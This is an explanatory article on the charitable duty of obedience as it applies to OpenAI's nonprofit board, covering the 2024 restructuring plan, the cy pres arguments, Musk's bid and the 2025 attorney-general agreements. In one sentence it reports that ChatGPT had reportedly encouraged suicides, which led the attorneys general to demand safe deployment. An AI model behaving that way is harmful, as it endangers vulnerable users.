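# The duty of obedience to charitable purpose and OpenAI's nonprofit board

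## What does the law require of a charity's board, and what is OpenAI's purpose?

The duty of obedience requires a charity's directors to keep the organisation to the charitable purpose written into its founding document, and to the law. The cases that define it concern hospitals and family foundations. It came to matter for artificial intelligence because a charity controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. That charity was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025 and is now the OpenAI Foundation ("the nonprofit" for short). Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

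In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and focus on grants. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the directors were bound to the purpose and could not trade it for money. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. In October it completed a different restructuring, the recapitalization, under which the nonprofit kept control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. How far the duty of obedience constrains the directors depends on what the law requires of them and what OpenAI's stated purpose is, and both are less settled than the public argument suggested.

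### How OpenAI was built before 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no stock or owners. Its founders expected donations to pay for the research. *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission* (Chan Loui, 2024) reports that donations brought in about $130 million of the $1 billion OpenAI needed. In 2019 the board set up a business underneath the charity to take investors' money. The pressing cost was computing power. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that developing GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years before.

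The new business was a partnership, OpenAI LP, whose investors agreed to cap their returns at up to 100 times their investment. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the business through a small managing entity it owned, OpenAI GP LLC. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes this entity as the general partner of OpenAI LP (the partner that runs the business, while the others mostly supply money) and the manager of OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct every part of the business, however much of the profit went to others.

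OpenAI's contracts also put the mission ahead of profit. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), the nonprofit reported that it had required the partnership agreement to give its charitable purposes priority over maximizing profits. Investors and employees agreed to this. The cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the entities in the structure, carried a warning that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the entity might never make one.

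At the end of 2020, the nonprofit itself reported only $21.4 million in assets and eleven employees. It listed GPT-3 among its accomplishments, achieved through its control of OpenAI LP. It had little besides that control and a claim on future profits.

Chan Loui doubted that the safeguards would work. OpenAI counted a director as independent if that person owned no equity in OpenAI, so someone with a stake in one of its business partners could still qualify. The hundredfold cap might also never take effect. Chan Loui pointed out that even shares in the highly successful chipmaker Nvidia had risen only about thirtyfold in five years. If the cap was loose and the test of independence narrow, much would depend on how the directors understood their job.

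### Care, loyalty and obedience

Directors of businesses and directors of charities both owe a duty of care, which means deciding with reasonable attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests before their own. But they serve different ends. Directors of a Delaware business company serve the stockholders' interest and may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end, according to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. A charity has no stockholders, and its board owes its duties to the charity's purposes, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains.

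The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law does not rank the three. The people affected cannot sue if the balance goes against them, and courts review the directors' choice under the business judgment rule, which means they defer to directors who decide in good faith, with due care and without a conflict of interest. Latsonas (2026) writes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have yet to define what the balancing requires.

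So a PBC's directors may favour the public benefit, but almost no one can force them to. The old operating agreement put OpenAI's mission above everything else. A PBC's directors don't have to do this unless the certificate of incorporation says so. Not for Private Gain, a coalition opposed to the restructuring, pressed this point with the attorneys general.

Lawyers disagree about whether obedience is a separate duty. The New York Law Journal's *The Duties of Governing Board Members* lists care, loyalty and obedience as three separate duties. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* names only care and loyalty, and ties both to the charity's purposes. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz similarly write that directors owe their duties to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes". (Horwitz was also the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's Restatement on charitable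 nonprofits, a summary of the law that courts consult but need not follow.) The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI doesn't name obedience but requires it in substance, because it obliges the nonprofit's directors to act to further the mission and, as a separate item, to act with loyalty and care.

The disagreement is mostly about labels. Under all of these views, a charity's director may not treat the charity's purpose as one interest to weigh among several.

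The main Delaware authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, held about 80% of its assets in the stock of one company, Alleghany, and faced a special tax unless it sold most of that stock. In 1985 its directors swapped, at market prices, about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Each director held a large block of Alleghany stock, and one chaired the company. Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal as a breach of duty. The court asked whether the directors had acted consistently with the foundation's charitable purposes, found the swap fundamentally fair, and upheld the dismissal of all claims.

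The court wrote that the people who control such a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They have this duty because the charity exists for a limited purpose, not a general one like a business. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, relied heavily on that passage. It also relied on the court's further statement that an action that palpably threatens the charity's goals is outside the corporation's legal powers.

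The directors won *Oberly* despite this strong language. The Kirby Foundation's purpose covered religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational work of every kind, so almost any sound use of its money would have satisfied it. OpenAI's purpose has a single subject. *Oberly* gives little guidance on how the special duty works when the purpose is that specific, so a Delaware judge would have to decide.

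A closer case comes from New York, where in 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital asked a court for permission to sell its building to a cancer centre and a property developer. According to the opinion in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*, the statute required the terms to be fair and reasonable and the sale to further the hospital's purposes. The court refused. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a summary for students, the duty of obedience required the board to put the hospital's historic mission first. The board could sell to pay for a new mission only as a carefully chosen last resort, and not because the land was valuable. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000), a report in the medical press, says the hospital had to consider all the offers and choose the one that best reflected its mission.

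So a fair price settled only half of the question, and this is the part of the case most useful against a charity that wants to sell control of something. But the decision does not bind a judge in Delaware, because New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name, and it was applying a New York statute.

### The words that bind, and the words that do not

The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the document that created it under Delaware law, states its purpose. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the original text, dated 8 December 2015. The nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to open source it "when applicable". The corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain, and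 a later article of the certificate irrevocably dedicated all of its property to these purposes. The certificate did not mention AGI or safety.

The purpose cited in the fight over the restructuring, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", was written later. Not for Private Gain traces it to amended articles that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020, about a year after it created the capped-profit business.

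This change is bigger than it may look. A foundation that only gave money to AI researchers could have satisfied the 2015 clause. The 2020 clause instead specifies an outcome, and a charity that already controls a leading AI developer would struggle to argue that making grants is the better way to achieve it. Commentators were slow to notice the change. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz still quoted the 2015 purpose in 2024, as did the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025.

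OpenAI has rewritten its purpose once, and its directors can try to change it again, but they must follow the current purpose until they have done so. Only the directors had a vote on the earlier change, because the 2015 certificate provided for no members and the bylaws gave members' rights, including the vote on amendments, to the serving directors. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, observed that nonprofit corporation law grew out of business law, which lets boards set an enterprise's goals, and that holding a charity to its mission may therefore seem an empty idea if it has no members or donors. OpenAI did have donors, who gave it $130.5 million. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz note that a charity's board must typically notify regulators if it wants to change the charity's purposes, and that Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted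 to those purposes. If a purpose fails altogether, a court may redirect the assets to a similar one under the rule called cy pres.

People often cite two other texts instead of the certificate. One is the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. It contains the familiar sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and OpenAI's lawyers cited it, rather than the certificate, when they told California's attorney general what the mission "has been". In the Charter, OpenAI also declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty so broad could constrain anyone. The Charter is not the nonprofit's founding document, but it did have some contractual force, because investors and employees agreed that OpenAI's obligation to it came before their returns.

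The other is the mission line on the nonprofit's annual tax return. In the return for 2020, signed in November 2021, OpenAI described its mission as advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". It had used that wording at its 2015 launch and was still using it nineteen months after amending its articles. OpenAI later reworded the line and eventually dropped the word "safely" from it. The deletion may reflect the organisation's priorities, but it did not amend the certificate, which is what binds the directors.

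The Charter and the tax returns could still matter as evidence. *Not for Private Gain* explains that Delaware's courts give a certificate its plain meaning and consider outside material only if the text is ambiguous, while California's courts admit such material more readily. What counts as a benefit in the phrase "benefits all of humanity" is very much open to dispute.

The text is clear, though, that the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is at most a means to that. According to the Charter, OpenAI will try to build AGI itself but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build it. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI has blurred this distinction in its own documents. Its 2020 tax return described the mission as "the development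 of" AGI that benefits humanity, and in May 2025 its lawyers wrote that the mission was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity".

The slip matters because it turns a means into the end. If the purpose is to develop AGI, whatever raises money for chips and engineers serves it almost by definition. But if it is to ensure a good outcome, the board needs a reason to think the outcome will be better with OpenAI ahead. OpenAI argues that without capital, companies with no charitable commitment would overtake it. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim, and directors who rely on it ought to be able to defend it.

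A hypothetical example shows what difference the duty makes. Suppose a company has a new model ready, but its testers want three more months. Waiting would cost the company $2 billion in revenue. Releasing now carries a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would do $30 billion of harm to the public. The company would bear $5 billion of that through damages and lost customers.

A business company's board compares the $2 billion with the company's own expected loss of $0.5 billion, and the comparison favours release. The board may still wait, and a court would probably respect that decision, but the board must be able to explain how waiting serves the stockholders in the long run.

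If a charity's board with OpenAI's purpose made this decision, it would have to count all of the $3 billion in expected harm to the public. It would count the lost revenue only so far as the money would have furthered the purpose, for instance by paying for safety research. The board might honestly conclude that the money would do more good than the delay, and release the model. But it would not be allowed to release the model to spare investors a $2 billion loss.

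## Why did Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the board could not give up its purpose?

Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote about OpenAI before it proposed to take control away from the nonprofit. They began with November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman soon returned, and a year later seven of the board's nine members had served for less than twelve months.

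Press coverage of the dismissal centred on Altman, but Chan Loui and Horwitz, writing with the tax scholar Ellen Aprill in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, considered it as an exercise of the directors' duties. The directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise Altman, or even find out whether he was running the company to advance its charitable purposes. The three did not claim to know what had happened in the boardroom, but wrote that if this was the directors' concern, the directors had acted responsibly. The three gave little weight to the employees' protest because the employees stood to gain from a business worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

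They also foresaw that a new board might dissolve the charity, or rewrite its purposes to suit the business. By the end of 2024, the new board was considering something close to rewriting the purposes.

### The December 2024 plan

In October 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, at a valuation of about $157 billion. Chan Loui told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI would have to return the money if it did not restructure within two years.

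OpenAI published its plan in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* on 27 December 2024. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. This corporation would run and control all operations. The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Investors wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns.

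OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best resourced in history. It said the change was needed because the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". OpenAI presented this restriction as a defect, but it fairly describes a charity director's duty.

### The argument from cy pres

Chan Loui and Horwitz replied in February 2025 with a Bloomberg Law article, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. They start from the premise that a charity's founders promise the public that it will advance its stated purpose. That promise covers the charity's assets, so the board cannot redirect them by a vote alone. Directors normally need a state court's approval, and the attorney general takes part in the case.

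The court applies cy pres in two steps. It first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It considers the proposed new purpose only if one of these is true, and the new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one.

OpenAI's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs to pursue it, and OpenAI was complaining that it had too little. That left impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz describe as ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI could say that investors disliked nonprofit control and would not pay for the computing it needed. Chan Loui and Horwitz answered that this might make it harder to win the race to AGI, but that winning was not the purpose. Chan Loui added, in an 80,000 Hours *Emergency pod* that month, that the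 certificate of incorporation never describes OpenAI as an AGI development company, and that developing AGI would not by itself earn a tax exemption.

Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the plan also failed the second step. Grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good, but they have little to do with AGI. Chan Loui suspected that OpenAI was copying the conversions of the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became businesses and attorneys general required them to set up foundations with the proceeds. But those foundations had to work on health, so their purpose stayed close to the original one.

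Chan Loui and Horwitz write about purposes, charitable assets and fiduciary duties. The phrase "duty of obedience" does not appear in their Bloomberg Law article, their earlier piece with Aprill, or Chan Loui's April 2025 article for the online journal ProMarket. But Horwitz states the same rule in other words in the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *Changing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could have big consequences*, saying that the charity's purpose must prevail whenever a nonprofit clashes with its for-profit partner.

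Their choice of words has a legal consequence. If directors are accused of breaching a duty, a court will ask how they behaved and will usually give them the benefit of the doubt. Their good faith is a weak defense against a claim that the assets belong to a particular purpose.

### What they would have accepted

Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit could pursue roughly the same purpose without remaining the parent company, if three conditions were met.

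- It would have to receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control and an interest in the value OpenAI expected to create. Enough of this would have to be in cash, or easy to sell, for the nonprofit to operate.
- More than half of its directors would have to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, a stricter test than OpenAI's own.
- Its work would have to include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, OpenAI among them.

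Fair value was hard to establish. By November 2024, Chan Loui had heard estimates from about $37 billion to $80 billion. The nonprofit's right to profits began only after investors had reached their cap, which was up to 100 times their money. Microsoft alone had invested more than $10 billion, so investors might receive the first $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. That right was worth nothing in most futures, but Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, pointed out that a 1% chance of $100 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average. Investors who wanted the cap removed presumably thought they might reach it.

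The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was even harder to price. Buyers often pay 20% to 40% extra for a controlling stake, and Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed the nonprofit should receive such a premium. But that premium reflects what control is worth to someone who wants to make money. The nonprofit had control so that it could guide how OpenAI developed AGI, a position Chan Loui called "in a way priceless".

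Other specialists disagreed about whether money could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Encode, an AI policy group, and the law professors who signed the *Not for Private Gain* letter opposed removing the nonprofit from control. A group of foundations that wrote to California's attorney general was more concerned that the nonprofit receive a fair price. Experts who spoke to the journalist Garrison Lovely for Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* also saw fair compensation as the key question.

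Chan Loui was willing to consider a price because the board might not be able to use the control it had. The nonprofit had part-time directors and, in 2022, about $19 million in assets, yet it was supposed to direct a company worth thousands of times more. In March 2025 Chan Loui wondered whether a well-funded and truly independent nonprofit could do better from outside. The question is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the purpose requires control. If a strong watchdog would be enough, much of the case against the December plan was about its terms.

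### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025, three days before the Bloomberg Law article appeared, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, was suing it, and owned a competitor, xAI. Reports had suggested that the nonprofit would get $30 billion to $40 billion under OpenAI's own plan.

Horwitz told Fortune (2025) that no person or business could buy the nonprofit itself. It could sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have done, but its board would have to make that decision, and attorneys general and courts would be involved in a deal of this size. According to a second Fortune report (2025), OpenAI's board, unlike the board of a business, had no duty to take the best price. Horwitz treated the price as secondary to whether the board should sell charitable assets at all, according to the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy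 and Nonprofits, the UCLA centre that Chan Loui directs.

Chan Loui thought the board had to consider Musk's offer because the board had already proposed giving up the nonprofit's interest for compensation. She thought it should ask whether Musk had the money, who would sit on the nonprofit's board afterwards, and how the sale would affect the charitable purpose. Altman publicly refused the offer at once, although the decision was not his to make.

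The directors unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. In a letter quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, they said that Musk's side had added new conditions in a court filing and that the bid was "not a bid at all". They added that it was, in any event, "not in the best interests of OAI's mission". Their lawyer had already described the mission as the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

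This was a good legal answer, but it made OpenAI's plans harder to defend. If the directors may refuse $97.4 billion because a sale would harm the mission, they must show that giving control to OpenAI's own investors would serve the mission, as well as that the price is fair. They could have said that Musk ran a competitor and might appoint poor directors, and that they trusted OpenAI's management more. But Altman led the company and also sat on the nonprofit's board. A deal with insiders needs closer scrutiny than the refusal of an outsider's offer, because a refusal leaves the charity's position unchanged.

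Chan Loui said the bid set "kind of a floor" for the price. It was not a legal minimum, since the board could argue that Musk lacked the money or was paying extra to hurt a competitor. The bid was not obviously generous either. It was 62% of OpenAI's last valuation, but only 37% of the $260 billion at which the Japanese investor SoftBank was then discussing an investment. Even so, anyone who proposed to pay the nonprofit $40 billion would now have to justify the lower price.

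### OpenAI's case for the plan

OpenAI mainly argued that the mission needed capital. Donations had fallen far short, and in 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed conventional shares.

The argument is worth taking seriously because control of OpenAI helps the nonprofit only while OpenAI matters. Bethany McLean, a journalist who interviewed Chan Loui for Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), observed that a $300 billion valuation could fall to nothing if the company lost its edge. A board that kept full control of a failing laboratory would formally obey its purpose but achieve very little.

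There was some evidence that investors were serious about wanting OpenAI's structure changed. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure. Lovely, who obtained the letter for Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, pointed out that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Many investors could still have declined. The terms of the next round are better evidence. OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025, and Chan Loui reported that it might have to return $20 billion unless it restructured by the end of the year.

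OpenAI also argued that a richer nonprofit could do more. Chris Lehane, one of its executives, wrote that the money would give nonprofits AI tools and support research, medicine and education, according to Fortune (2025). Wiblin doubted that even hundreds of billions in grants would buy as much influence over AGI as control of OpenAI provides, because foundations struggle to find good uses for more than a few billion dollars outside the companies doing the work.

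Chan Loui gave perhaps the best version of OpenAI's case in another 80,000 Hours *Emergency pod*, recorded in March 2025. On this view, there are bad actors in the race to build AGI and OpenAI is one of the good ones, so humanity would benefit if OpenAI built it first. OpenAI could raise enough money to do that only if the nonprofit gave up control, so the restructuring would serve the nonprofit's purpose.

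That would be a reason for the nonprofit to offer investors better terms, perhaps by lifting the cap. It is a weaker reason to give up control, and no reason to switch to health and education. Eldar and Orberg (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, note that companies under nonprofit control often perform strongly, although few of them can have needed as much capital as OpenAI. The nonprofit also kept control in the recapitalization of October 2025, so control cannot have been an insurmountable obstacle.

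### The legal objections

Chan Loui understood OpenAI's position to be that the plan changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. Chan Loui thought this was plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

The certificate supports OpenAI's position more than that reply suggests. The nonprofit is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", and it may support efforts to distribute the technology "and its associated benefits". The purpose clause, as Chan Loui quotes it, does not mention controlling a company. A foundation that paid for AI safety research would fit these words without cy pres, and one that paid for AI tools in clinics might, but one that made general health care grants would not. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's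 president, as saying that the true mission is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. Opponents of the plan used this statement against OpenAI's wish to be first, but it also implies that owning an AGI developer is only a means to that mission.

So OpenAI could have made a respectable case for a different plan, in which the nonprofit gave up control of the company and worked on AGI from outside. The directors would still have had to explain why this would achieve more than keeping control.

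Chan Loui argues that a board may choose a new purpose for the future, but not for assets the charity already has. Delaware lets charities amend their certificates, and OpenAI's directors had done so in 2020. But on her view, amending the purpose would leave them with almost nothing to redirect, since nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth lay in its existing rights over the company. Chan Loui and Horwitz had been more guarded in 2024, when they wrote that a board's power to make such a change depends on the state's law and on the restrictions attached to the assets.

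The rule about existing assets could also help OpenAI. The nonprofit set up the business in 2019, when its certificate still had the 2015 clause about funding AI research, development and distribution. If assets remain tied to the purpose a charity had when it acquired them, OpenAI could argue that the looser 2015 clause governs its stake. That would make it easier for the nonprofit to become a funder of AI research, but not a funder of hospitals.

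The business judgment rule is probably OpenAI's best defence. Nonprofit law relies on disinterested private people to make the most important decisions about the public interest, with very little oversight from regulators, as an article in ProMarket explains. Most judges would rather not decide whether humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead. If directors without a conflict of interest studied the question carefully and decided that it was, a court would probably defer to them. Chan Loui expected liability insurance to protect directors who reviewed the information diligently, and agreed with an interviewer that the duty had "no teeth" against them personally.

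But the rule protects directors' choices about how to pursue the purpose and does not let them replace it. It also presumes that directors have no conflict of interest, so Altman and anyone with a stake in OpenAI's partners would have had to stay out of the decision.

Chan Loui considered OpenAI's purpose very specific, contrary to the last objection, that benefiting all of humanity is too vague a purpose to enforce. Many charities' certificates end with a catch-all clause that permits any charitable purpose, but OpenAI's has no such clause. Even if a judge could not define a benefit to humanity, the judge could see that a literacy programme is not about AGI.

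The vagueness is a problem when it comes to speed. Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host, asked Chan Loui to imagine that AGI would cure all diseases, so that reaching it a month earlier would save millions of lives. Zingales did not think this made speed the charity's mission, and Chan Loui agreed, but the certificate's wording does not rule it out. A board that sincerely believed in those cures could race to AGI and say, with some justification, that it was following its purpose.

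## What did the attorneys general do, and what did they obtain?

Stockholders who think a company's directors have failed it can sue on its behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders or outside members who could do the same. It exists to benefit everyone, and someone with no more at stake than the rest of the public usually cannot bring such a case, so the law leaves most enforcement to state attorneys general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

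Two attorneys general have this power over OpenAI. Kathy Jennings of Delaware has it because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law defines its directors' duties. Rob Bonta of California has it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. A California statute makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

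As charity regulators, the attorneys general have power over the company only through the nonprofit. They can ask whether the nonprofit's directors have used their control properly, but charity law gives them no say over a PBC whose own directors favour profit. If the nonprofit lost control of the company, the attorneys general would lose most of their oversight, as Not for Private Gain warned them in April 2025.

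### From the first letters to the decisions

Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of OpenAI's plans, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California wrote to OpenAI on 6 December, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, the letter cited the clauses that irrevocably dedicate OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose. The state asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January what the assets were worth and how it meant to transfer them.

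Opponents of the plan did not all want the same thing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued since 2023 that OpenAI already behaved like a business and should have to become one and pay an entirely separate nonprofit for control. Public Citizen's model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock in the 1990s.

The *Not for Private Gain* letter of 17 April 2025 asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They said the plan was like a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They pointed out that if a public benefit corporation neglected its public benefit, only its shareholders could sue, and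 shareholders mostly want higher returns.

OpenAI reversed course on 5 May and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted the change. OpenAI also confirmed in the announcement that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Chan Loui saw some reason to celebrate but wanted to see what would back up the word "control".

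A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why that word might mean little. If the nonprofit dismissed the company's directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance the mission against profit and other interests, and might have to make the same choice. The coalition therefore asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above every other interest.

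The negotiations also covered products already on the market. After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general told the board in September that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. They evidently thought that a purpose about AGI also applied to today's chatbots.

Bonta's office signed the California agreement, a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the Delaware statement, a Statement of No Objection with conditions, the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. No judge decided whether the recapitalization furthered the charitable purpose, or applied the cy pres test that Chan Loui and Horwitz had relied on. Bonta agreed only not to object, on condition that OpenAI's information was complete and accurate,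 and he reserved all other rights.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The two documents impose nearly the same conditions. Paragraph 5 of the California agreement is the provision that requires obedience in substance, because it lists acting "in support and furtherance of the Mission" separately from loyalty and care. The separate item would be redundant if loyalty and care already covered it. Directors who studied a proposal thoroughly and had no personal interest in it could still breach that item by approving the proposal if it did not further the mission.

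OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that paragraph 5 adds nothing to the directors' existing duties because it applies "in accordance with Delaware law." But OpenAI has signed a description of those duties that lists the mission separately, so it would find it awkward to argue later that good faith and careful study are enough.

Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. The wording fits the nonprofit's board better than the company's, since a PBC's directors normally have to consider stockholders' interests.

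The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N shares. Under paragraph 2, these shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that this takes a two-thirds vote and that they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owns 26% of the company's ordinary shares, so if it voted them all against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to be voted in favour.

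Paragraph 7 also requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors. The requirement does not cover budgets, product plans or the choice of chief executive, all of which the nonprofit could direct through its managing entity before the recapitalization.

Paragraph 2 also lets the nonprofit's board decide when, "if ever", to give up the Class N shares. So the agreement does not rule out a later attempt at what OpenAI proposed in December 2024. The directors would presumably have to notify California first, and paragraph 5 would apply to their decision. The dispute over whether the purpose allows the nonprofit to give up control would then start again.

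Paragraph 8 is probably the most important term. It requires a clause in the company's certificate that allows directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the earlier example of a model whose testers want three more months, the company's directors could no longer release it just to save $2 billion of revenue. They could still argue that the revenue would serve the mission, as a charity's board could.

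Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if a model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

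The committee's weak point is its capacity. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the *Not for Private Gain* letters, said in an interview in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff when the deal closed. All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Whitmer doubted that they would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars. Paragraph 13 could help, because it obliges the company to give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

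Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's directors who did not also serve on the company's board. Paragraph 14 required a second such director within a year. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge who qualifies. Obsolete noted that three of the eight directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. If neither they nor Altman counted as independent, only four of the eight would, one short of a majority.

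Paragraphs 17 to 19 give the public and the attorney general more information than they had before:

- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

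Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. But the right to notice doesn't include the power to veto the change, so an attorney general who objected would still have to negotiate or go to court.

Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so a California judge might have to decide what fiduciary duties OpenAI's directors have under Delaware law. The agreement sets no penalties, and neither side can end it alone. Its main advantage for the attorney general is that a broken promise is easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty. A court can check whether the company has published a report, but it would probably defer to the directors on whether a product launch served humanity.

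Some of the agreement does not concern the charitable purpose. Paragraph 1 keeps both headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise to stay among the concessions, alongside the protection of charitable assets. OpenAI executives had reportedly said that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way, though Altman later said he had told Bonta it would not make that threat. Obsolete concluded that the outcome was always more political than legal, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become very powerful. The headquarters clause gives that view some support, although a purely political settlement would hardly have needed paragraph 8.

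### Where the company may still weigh profit

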